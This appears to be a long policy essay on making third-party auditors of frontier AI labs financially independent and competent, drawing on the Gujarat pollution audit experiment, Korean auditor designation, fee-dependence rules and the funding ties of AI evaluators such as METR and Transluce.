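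Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, when 59% did. Most of the invented readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance were 80% less common, though particle readings still bunched suspiciously just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore came from the arrangement rather than from better auditors. A board choosing an auditor has reason to consider how the auditor is appointed and paid, as well as its character.

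About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the treated plants was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between readings). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The White House accord provides no such penalties, so an AI company's board would have to impose consequences itself.

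### Why nobody knows which part worked

Each treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks or the accuracy pay contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If fees were flat but plants chose their own auditors, they would still look for lenient ones. An assigned auditor who was paid too little could not afford to take the readings. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would win auditors business if plants could choose them.

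There are some weaker clues. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose readings had recently been back-checked became more accurate, even at plants outside the scheme. The higher fee alone probably did little, because doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, and the average payment rose by only 21,000.

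Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and now requires auditors to be randomly assigned, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A government that adopted only random assignment for AI audits could not count on an 80% improvement.

Other differences matter too. A second team can repeat a pollution reading within days, and can do the same for parts of an access-control audit, such as listing who holds permissions or checking whether a test query reaches the log. A judgement that a fault is "low severity" is much harder to back-check. Many of Gujarat's auditors were knowingly making up numbers. Incentives should curb that kind of misconduct most easily, and might do less to reduce the bias in the experiments by Moore and colleagues. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to draw from. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last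 more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs, as is surely the case at a frontier lab.

The reform did not make more plants submit to an audit, either. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report, though the law required one.

### State-appointed auditors in South Korea

South Korea has tried something similar with company accounts. After an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding came to light in 2015, the country changed its law. A company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must use one named by the financial authorities for the next three, though the company still pays the auditor. The first audits under this rule covered 2020.

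Studies mostly find that designation improved quality. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, looked at earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profit between years to make results look steady, and found that designation was associated with better reporting. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, a Korean study of audit quality under designation and free choice, has a stronger design because it compares how designated and other companies changed once the system began. It finds a significant improvement at the designated companies. But designated auditors also worked longer hours for higher fees, so the gain may owe as much to extra work as to independence.

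The measures of quality are open to dispute too. Researchers often use discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain. These fell sharply, but Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports the companies' response that designated auditors may simply have insisted on the most conventional treatment of everything. That is a fair point, and a similar problem could arise in AI. An auditor with no reason to please a lab might protect herself by calling every fault severe, and the board would then struggle to tell which ones were urgent. Mun (2023) notes that the government does not publish the names of the companies it designates, so researchers have to work out who they are.

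The costs are easier to see. The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. Designation cannot explain all of that increase, because the average includes companies that still chose their own auditors. But it weakened companies' bargaining position, and Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that half of listed companies had come under some form of designation. By 2023 the government was considering a longer period of free choice or a shorter period of designation, while observers complained that there was too little research to base a decision on, according to Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*.

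A company that cannot turn down an auditor has little power to bargain over the fee. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing fees in advance, and anyone who takes the choice of auditor away from a lab should probably set the fee too.

### Leaving the choice with the company

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one way of paying AI auditors, because so few studies have tested the alternatives. They want more research, but boards and legislators have to choose before it is done. The arrangements below differ most in what a lab could do to an auditor whose report it disliked.

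| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What a lab could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company choice | Executives | The lab | End the contract |
| Board committee | Independent directors | The lab | Lobby the directors |
| Pooled fund or levy | The fund | All the labs together | Withhold its share, if payment is voluntary |
| Government appointment | A public agency | The lab, a levy or taxpayers | Lobby the agency |
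| Licensed verifiers | The lab, from a licensed list | The lab | Switch to a more lenient verifier |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, from the lab's premium | Switch to a less demanding insurer |

Letting a lab choose its own auditor is the easiest option to arrange. The lab knows who can do the work, and it can sign a contract in the few weeks left before the deadline of 31 December 2026. Defenders of this option can also argue that reputation rewards honest auditors, since their approval should be worth more to a lab with nothing to hide. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to count for more where there are few auditors. But they conclude from recent American history that reputation is not enough without regulation. They also describe a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one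 paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

A lab can, however, reduce its own influence over its auditor. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which clients would pay for their ratings up front. A lab could similarly commit itself to an auditor for several years and give up control of the whole fee, which would be paid whatever the reports contained. In the invented example, the auditor would then have almost nothing to lose by reporting an unwelcome finding until renewal approached, though she might still think of the lab as her client.

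An independent board committee would take the choice away from the executives whom the access controls are meant to restrain. Enron had such a committee and it did not help, because a committee's toughness depends on its members. But a board can set one up without waiting for a new law or for other companies to agree, and directors who may be personally blamed for a disaster have some reason to want the truth. Under the December timetable, though, the auditor is due a month before the committee, so executives may well choose the first auditors. At its first meeting, the committee could review that choice and establish that only it can end the contract.

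### Pooling the money

A common fund would come closer to the Gujarat arrangement. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels it cites, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for their financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. It would also move them between companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

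These sums may be too small. Anthropic's share of its programme with Accenture is at least $200 million a year, four times the top of that range. Not all of that money will go to evaluation, and labs' capital spending has grown since 2025, but a fund meant to pay for evaluators inside every lab would probably need a higher rate.

A more serious worry is that the labs would control the fund through their contributions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by the large AI companies, could start the fund, with industry helping to write the rules on who qualifies. If payment is voluntary, a lab that dislikes its assessor can stop paying, and the other labs may not object much. A compulsory levy, like the one the United States created for the PCAOB, would address this and require only a modest law. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay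 for a large expansion of AI auditing. The law would also need to require labs to admit whoever the fund sends, because an assessor without access cannot find anything, even with a secure salary.

### Letting government appoint or audit

If a public agency audits the labs itself, no lab can dismiss the auditor, but the agency is difficult to staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of public employees to do this, as nuclear safety and medical regulation do. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart, CAISI, had substantially fewer resources.

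Government may also have interests of its own. Public officials could be among the people who want to use a powerful model secretly. An agency may not be a demanding auditor if it wants a lab's best model for military work, or if its head owes the job to a politician friendly with the lab.

Both problems shrink if the agency appoints the auditor but leaves the audit to a private firm. The agency then needs only a list of qualified firms and a way to choose among them. A public draw would make favouritism harder. Stein and colleagues expect an auditor chosen by the company to be lenient so that it will be hired again, whereas one appointed by a public body has to do good work to win its next appointment. They add that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest, often from consulting, so the agency would have to check for those. A draw among only a few qualified firms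 will not offer much variety, but even a draw between two would stop a company from picking the more lenient one.

The option closest to what worked in Gujarat would combine a compulsory levy, a randomly assigned auditor, a fixed fee and back-checks. No other option has experimental evidence behind it.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Hadfield and Clark propose a new kind of private regulator in *Regulatory Markets*. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) Government would set the required outcomes, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and license private organisations to check that developers achieve them. Developers would have to buy this oversight but could choose the supplier. In theory, private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency could, and competition would keep their methods up to date. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S.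 House of Representatives, takes a similar approach. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomes the bill because it would create a market for verification and draw engineers into the field, which would help because expertise is scarce.

However, labs would still choose and pay their verifiers, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. Verifiers would compete for the labs' business, and a lab may prefer a quick and lenient verifier to a thorough one. Supporters reply that a verifier caught being lenient would lose its licence. Fathom, which campaigns for the licensing model, writes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that licensed evaluators would have rules to protect their financial independence, whereas a rival proposal from OpenAI would let developers retain their own outside auditor.

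Licensing did not prevent misreporting in Gujarat. The regulator could strike auditors off, but they still misreported 29% of readings. The regulator seldom checked their work, so the threat of losing a licence was weak. In the calculation, a licence increases what an auditor loses if exposed but does little to make exposure more likely. Frequent back-checks would make the reply much stronger. Letting the licensing body assign verifiers to labs would also strengthen it, but verifiers would then compete for the regulator's approval instead of for clients, which removes much of what makes the scheme a market.

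### Making an insurer bear the loss

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law and AI has also published, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that must pay for a disaster wants to know about faults beforehand. As an invented example, suppose a lab has $1 billion of cover, and a hidden fault raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.5% to 1.5%. The fault would add $10 million a year to the insurer's expected losses, so the insurer would be willing to pay an auditor to find and report it.

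The idea goes back at least to the aftermath of Enron, when Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed insurance against false financial statements. A company would buy cover for its shareholders' losses, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish the size of its cover and the premium, so investors could see which companies' accounts an insurer thought risky. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so apparently nobody had tried Ronen's plan by then.

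Insurers sometimes reduce risk as well as pay for losses. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs her house gets nothing for the protection this gives her neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street gains from every house made safer.

But insurers may not want this business. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Insurance against cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent. Victims kept most attacks quiet, so insurers began by covering mainly data breaches, the one kind that companies had to report, according to the Institute for Law and AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that this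 market took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers priced the risk without ever developing a way to verify their customers' security.

Supporters of AI insurance see several ways around a reluctant market. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory, government-run insurance programme in which developers of the largest models pay a risk-based fee for each training run. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), suggests a mutual insurer in which the frontier companies' own money is at stake. The companies would review one another's incidents, and each would have a reason to care if the others were careless. But each would also be subject to the rules it helps to enforce, and might prefer lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues' paper lists Dattani and Trout as working for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in AI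 insurance.

Pressure could also come from companies that insure the labs' customers and would not depend on any lab for business. Miles Brundage, the lead author of that paper, has suggested that insurers covering large businesses against interruption could demand audits of the AI models those businesses rely on, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

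Insurance works best for harms that lead to a claim, such as a model error that shuts down a factory. If an executive secretly uses a model to gain power, there may be no claim for years, or ever, and the policy may well exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the people who bought it. An insurer would therefore have good reason to hire a strict auditor to check the model's reliability, but much less reason to find out who can switch off the log.

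## Checking the auditor's other financial ties

Even if a common fund or a public agency pays for the audit, the auditor may have other financial ties to the lab. She may sell consulting to the lab, own its shares, depend on gifts from its staff or use its models for free. A board can ask each candidate for three years of figures on all of these, beginning with fees.

### Fees from one lab and from the whole industry

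An audit firm that earns little of its income from a client can afford to lose that client. DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large audit firms should therefore be more independent than small ones. The share of a firm's income that comes from one client is called fee dependence. Under the European Union's Regulation 537/2014, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company, bank or insurer it audits for three years in a row must tell that client's audit committee and discuss how to protect its independence. The committee must then consider asking a second auditor to review the work before the audit report is issued. If the share stays above 15%, the committee can let the firm continue for at most two more years.

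Suppose an evaluator earns $12 million a year, including $2.4 million from one lab. That is 20% of its income, so the evaluator fails the test. A second evaluator also earns $12 million, but gets $1.2 million from each of three labs. It passes because no lab supplies more than 10% of its income, even though 30% comes from the industry.

The second evaluator is safer only if the labs act separately. If one lab drops it over a tough report, the evaluator loses $1.2 million. If each of the other two labs then follows with probability *p*, its expected loss in millions is 1.2 + 2.4*p*. At *p* = 0.5 that is $2.4 million, as much as the first evaluator would lose. A board should therefore ask what share of an evaluator's income comes from the whole industry, as well as what share comes from the lab.

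The 15% threshold is hard for a specialist to meet. Six companies signed the White House accord, and an evaluator whose only income was equal fees from all six would get 16.7% of it from each. A strict cap would favour nonprofits funded by gifts and large firms with many other clients, and both have other ties to check.

Accenture easily passes the fee test. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if Anthropic's $200 million a year for their joint programme all went to Accenture as fees, it would make up only about 0.3% of revenue. But Andersen as a firm could also have afforded to lose Enron, and the partner in charge still wasn't independent. The board should therefore ask what percentage of revenue Anthropic's fees make up at Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation, and how far the lead partner's pay depends on keeping Anthropic as a client.

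### Consulting and other work

Enron paid Andersen more for other work than for the audit, and many people blamed those fees for what went wrong. Starting in 2001, American companies had to publish what they paid their auditors, so researchers could test the idea. Two studies published in 2002 seemed to contradict each other.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) looked for signs that managers had adjusted their companies' reported profits. One was large discretionary accruals, the measure researchers later used in South Korea. Another was a profit that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Both signs were more common at companies where non-audit services made up a larger share of the auditor's fees.

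DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial distress. An auditor who seriously doubts that a client will survive another year must give a public warning, called a going-concern opinion. Clients dread these warnings because lenders and customers may leave. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, distressed companies that paid higher fees should have received fewer warnings, but the study found no significant link between the fees and the warnings.

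Both results could be right, because the studies measured different decisions. An auditor seldom has to defend letting an optimistic estimate pass, but she can expect lawsuits if she gives a clean report to a company that soon goes bankrupt. The same fee therefore has less influence on the second decision.

The link that Frankel and colleagues found also proved fragile. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, objected to measuring non-audit fees as a share of the total. A company that pays $60,000 for consulting and $40,000 for its audit has a higher share than one that pays $5 million for each, but the second company has far more influence over its auditor. They also adjusted the accruals for each company's performance and found no systematic evidence that non-audit work had compromised auditors' independence. Larcker and Richardson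 (2004), in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance*, found the link in only about 8.5% of companies, which tended to have weak governance.

*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. It found no significant link between restatements and the fees companies paid their auditor for designing financial systems or for internal audit, two services Congress had just banned auditors from selling to companies they audit. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditor had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful from the work.

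*A Review of Archival Auditing Research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) found little consistent evidence that non-audit services make audits worse. There is stronger evidence that investors distrust auditors who sell these services. None of the underlying studies assigned consulting contracts at random, so careful and careless companies may have bought different services.

Most of this research looked at fees companies were already paying. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) also looked at later purchases. It found signs that, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, audits were worse at companies that later bought more services from their auditor. An auditor's hope of new business may therefore matter more than its existing contracts.

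An AI auditor who rates a forgotten administrator account as "low severity" is making the kind of judgement that Frankel and colleagues studied. Few people will see the rating, and events may never prove it wrong. So the reassuring results on going-concern warnings probably don't carry over to AI audits. A board therefore has good reason to be strict about the auditor's other work, even though the average effect in accounting looks small.

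### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Accenture had extensive business with Anthropic before becoming an evaluator. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group, that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models, and that Accenture would become a premier partner. Accenture also sells help with installing Claude and has launched a cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI, with Anthropic.

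The European rules would not cover much of this. They ban some services and cap fees for the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over three years, but they count only what the client pays the auditor. Much of Accenture's gain from Claude comes from its own customers. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it could lose some of its own sales as well as Anthropic's goodwill. If it evaluated the safeguards on a model used in Cyber.AI, it would be judging part of its own product.

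Investors seem to value Accenture's relationship with Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the evaluation deal became public.

Three points count in Accenture's favour. Anthropic argues that the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. Accenture's customers would also suffer if Claude failed, which gives the firm some reason to look for faults. Finally, Accenture is not tied to one lab. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on the AI industry, and it would create another conflict of interest if Accenture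 ever evaluated OpenAI.

A board considering Accenture should ask how much revenue it earns from Claude, how much it expects to earn in three years, and whether anyone on the evaluation team earns a bonus from those sales. Separating the team's bonuses from those sales would help a little. A firm that gave up such sales while it evaluated the lab would be a much better choice, if the board could find one.

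### AEF-1 and stricter proposals

AI evaluators have begun to write rules of their own about such ties. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, issued *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard includes a checklist, and the AI Evaluator Forum counts METR, Transluce and SecureBio among its early adopters. Its main provisions on money are these:

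- The company whose system is under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2).
- The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy (section 2.3).
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation, including certain shareholdings (section 2.4).

Section 2.4 also asks about staff who work for the lab at the same time.

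Apart from the ban on control, these provisions rely on disclosure. An evaluator could sell a lab a lot of consulting, disclose it and still satisfy all three. The people who wrote the standard are also subject to it. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and the first author named on AEF-1, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance. New fields often write their own rules at first because nobody else knows enough to do it, but American accountants also policed themselves until 2002.

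Brundage and colleagues, including Stosz, go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to be free from commercial influence, not just to disclose it. They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard contract terms to stop labs from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

Anthropic's criteria are stricter than AEF-1 in one respect, since they rule out evaluators who own equity in the company they evaluate. They also rule out financial dependence, but a lab that applies this test itself can decide what counts as dependent.

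Outsiders often cannot check these ties. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which used AEF-1 to compare evaluation projects, had to judge independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret. A board can learn more by making an auditor's appointment conditional on seeing the contracts.

### Shares in the lab, and labs with shares in the auditor

United States rules bar a financial audit firm, and anyone working on the audit, from owning even one share in the client. Suppose an evaluator's employee owns $2 million of a lab's shares, and an unfavorable report would lower their price by 5%. If the lab deserved such a report, writing it would cost her $100,000, perhaps more than the evaluator could pay her as a bonus for good work.

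Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, comes close to the American rule. The organisation holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems. The word "significant" leaves some room for judgement that the American rule does not.

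A lab can also own part of the auditor, which is the concern with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. But AEF-1 would not exclude Goodfire even if Anthropic controlled it, because it forbids control only by the company under evaluation. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic does control Goodfire.

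Ownership by a rival creates different problems from ownership by the client. An assessor in Goodfire's position might be too harsh on OpenAI, or OpenAI might suspect this and dismiss a correct finding. OpenAI might also hesitate to share secrets with a company partly owned by a competitor, which would make faults harder to find. A small stake probably creates only a small risk of bias, but a board needs to know how large the stake is and whether it comes with a board seat or rights to information.

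Bak-Coleman describes how American heart specialists handle such ties when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with links to a competing drug company may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI audit could work the same way. Goodfire could gather evidence with its specialist methods, and an assessor without ties to any lab could decide how serious the findings were.

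Shareholdings can also change after an audit begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the agreement between a lab and its evaluator cover conflicts of interest. A useful clause would require the evaluator to tell the board about any new investment, gift or contract from a lab within days.

### Donors with a stake in the labs

Nonprofit evaluators avoid relying on fees by raising donations. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Its money comes from foundations, pooled funds, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, along with a small contract from the European AI Office.

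Transluce accepts gifts that METR would refuse. In 2025, it received 32% of its revenue as unrestricted gifts from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% as unrestricted gifts from those of OpenAI employees. It received no revenue from the AI companies themselves that year. Transluce has not done any paid evaluations, and it refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control.

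If the Anthropic employees' gifts were fees from a single client, they would be more than double the European threshold. How much they matter depends partly on how many people gave. If 32 employees each supplied 1% of Transluce's revenue, it could offend any one of them without much worry, but losing a single donor who supplied the full 32% could force it to lay off staff. Even 32 donors might all hold Anthropic shares, though, and if the company's value halved and the gifts fell in proportion, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue.

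The published figure also leaves some money out. Transluce counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if they worked for an AI developer when they gave. It would not count a researcher who had left Anthropic a month earlier with valuable shares, or an outside investor.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these wider financial ties undermine the independence of the whole group. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. METR, for example, thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending it to donors. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, whose Schmidt Sciences also supports METR, invested in the same round. Both may since have sold their shares or given them away, but METR's ban on gifts from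 company employees would not apply to either of them.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity stood between them and their inspectors. He also points to drug research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. But those sponsors were paying for research on their own products. A donor who owns some Anthropic shares and gives METR money without conditions has much less influence over the result.

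Bak-Coleman's argument is strongest on independence in appearance. He quotes METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders would probably trust METR a little less after reading about its donors' investments. But a map of who funds whom cannot show that any donor changed a finding.

It is also unclear which way donors would push. Many give because they fear that AI will be catastrophic, and they might welcome an alarming report. A donor with Anthropic shares might prefer a mild report on Anthropic and a harsh one on OpenAI. If Transluce has tested both companies' models in the same way, a board could check for this bias by asking someone without these ties whether similar results led to similar conclusions.

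The evaluators' policies offer an answer to Bak-Coleman. Somebody has to pay for evaluations, and a donor who attaches no conditions cannot cancel one halfway through, as a client might. Full disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust the result. METR considers independent funding crucial to its choice of research, and says on its donation page that it relies on a wide range of donors to keep its evaluations trustworthy. Common funds and levies for AI audits barely exist yet, so an evaluator that refused all such gifts would have to shrink or start charging the labs.

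Disclosure is the weaker part of this answer. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about this incentive, and those people did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosing a conflict may make people feel freer to act on it.

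Gifts without conditions are still better than fees from the lab, because no lab executive can withdraw them. METR's bar on gifts from lab employees is better than Transluce's disclosure of them, though an evaluator with fewer wealthy supporters might struggle to afford it. A board could ask any candidate to name each donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its income, and to find out whether that donor owns shares in a lab. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep such stakes secret, a gap that would be easy to close.

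### Free use of models

METR takes no money from labs, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which labs charge for use of their models. It describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

Free tokens for testing the lab's own model are a form of access, not a gift, just as a client gives a financial auditor access to its warehouse. Free tokens for the evaluator's other research or everyday programming are different because they save the evaluator money.

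They can also change the fee calculation. Suppose one of the three labs in the earlier example gives the second evaluator $1 million worth of free model use for its own research, on top of the $1.2 million fee. If the free use counts as income, that lab supplies $2.2 million of the evaluator's $13 million, or about 17%, and the evaluator no longer passes.

Transluce's policy allows it to accept computing credits if it discloses them in the research that used them. A stricter rule would let evaluators accept free tokens only for testing the lab that provides them, and require evaluators to pay the normal price for everything else. This could be expensive for a small nonprofit, and a common fund could reasonably cover the cost. Until one does, the board can ask how long the evaluator could keep working if the lab cut off its free tokens.

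## Finding people able to do the work

An auditor with no financial ties to the lab may still fail to find a forgotten administrator account. Finding it takes several kinds of knowledge, and few organisations outside the labs employ people with all of them. Before signing a contract, a board should ask for the name of the person who will cover each skill.

### Six skills for one claim

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests subjects for a lab's own audit team to examine, including access controls, logging, secure computing and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An outside auditor needs people who understand those subjects, along with someone who knows how models behave and someone who knows how to audit. The table's last column is a rough guide because firms rarely publish what their staff can do.

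| Skill | Work on the lab's claim | Who employs such people |
|---|---|---|
| Training and serving clusters | Find every place where the lab stores or runs the model, including backups | Mostly labs, cloud companies and supercomputing centres |
| Identity and key management | Work out which people and programs can get in, and who holds the encryption keys | Security firms, large accounting firms |
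| Logging | Check that every use leaves a record that the user cannot delete | Security firms, large accounting firms |
| Insider-threat security | Work out how a vice-president with one or two helpers would get round the controls, and stage the drill | Some security firms, intelligence agencies, labs |
| Model behaviour | Test whether automated programs that can use the model will pass on requests from people who are not on the list | Evaluators, government institutes, labs |
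| Audit method | Decide how much evidence is enough, record it and write the conclusion | Accounting firms |

People who understand clusters are probably the hardest to hire. A cluster is a group of computers, often with tens of thousands of processors, that work together to train a model or run it for users. Labs write much of the software that runs their clusters, so an outsider may not know, for example, that a program for restarting interrupted jobs keeps spare copies of the model.

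Accounting firms have relevant experience beyond checking invoices. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* predicts that AI audits will resemble System and Organization Controls (SOC) engagements, in which accountants examine the internal controls of a company that provides services to others. One type, SOC 2, covers information systems, and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, is consulting on changes to its criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). SOC 2 examiners already know how to compare a list of staff with the permissions in force. But SOC reports mainly concern customers' data at firms such as cloud providers and payroll processors (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), so an examiner used to payroll systems might not think to ask where spare copies of a model are kept.

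Even a team with all six skills can miss a fault if nobody combines what its members know. Suppose the identity specialist sees an old account with no recent activity and thinks it merely untidy. The cluster specialist knows one old machine can read the stored weights, but assumes nobody can log in to it. The logging specialist knows the same machine sends no records, but believes the lab has retired it. Somebody has to combine these three facts to see that the vice-president could copy the model unnoticed.

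### How many people there are

METR listed 27 people under technical staff in November 2026. Apollo Research and Transluce are also small, probably with no more than a few dozen technical staff each. The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff. The European AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but this included lawyers, economists and administrators. A reliable count for CAISI, the American institute, is hard to find.

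Adding these numbers would overstate the supply, because some of the bodies rely on one another. METR advises the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI and is a partner of the UK institute. It has run pilot risk assessments with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, four of the six signatories of the White House accord. If all six companies and several governments want help in the same month, many of them will be asking for the same people.

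Most of these people also work on testing models. METR has mainly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, and more recently whether anyone could detect and contain an agent that did something no human intended. The AI Security Institute's examples of its research areas include cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse, alignment and human influence, but none concerns which employees of a lab can copy its models. The institute does hire security engineers, and people who study how to contain an AI agent know something about permissions, so there is some overlap. But a board that takes "100 technical staff" to mean 100 people who could audit a cluster will greatly overestimate how many are able to do it.

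In an early statement, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Whether it took on more such work would depend partly on whether it could hire skilled people without neglecting its research. METR has more access now that its staff are entering Anthropic as embedded evaluators, but having only 27 people limits how many companies it can cover this way.

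### Pay at labs, evaluators and governments

In *FYI*, a fundraising appeal, METR called growing its team the central constraint on its work. Labs' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how they trained those models, so METR needs people who might otherwise work at a lab. It was competing for them while AI companies' pay was "skyrocketing".

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised research engineering jobs in the United States with base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those of the top labs, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. Suppose METR and a lab both offered an engineer a base salary of $400,000, and the lab added shares worth $500,000 a year. She would give up more than half of her total pay by choosing METR.

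Governments cannot match even the salaries labs pay. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, lists a salary of £65,000 to £145,000, or about $190,000 at the top. Ordinary US federal salaries stop just below $200,000. Labs pay less in London than in San Francisco, so the gap for a British engineer is narrower than these figures suggest, but it's still large.

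The British figure is for a post outside the government's normal pay framework for digital staff, and nearly half of it is an allowance. Someone on £145,000 receives a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395.

### Does an audit team have to mirror the lab?

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because auditors cannot audit a role that none of them understands.

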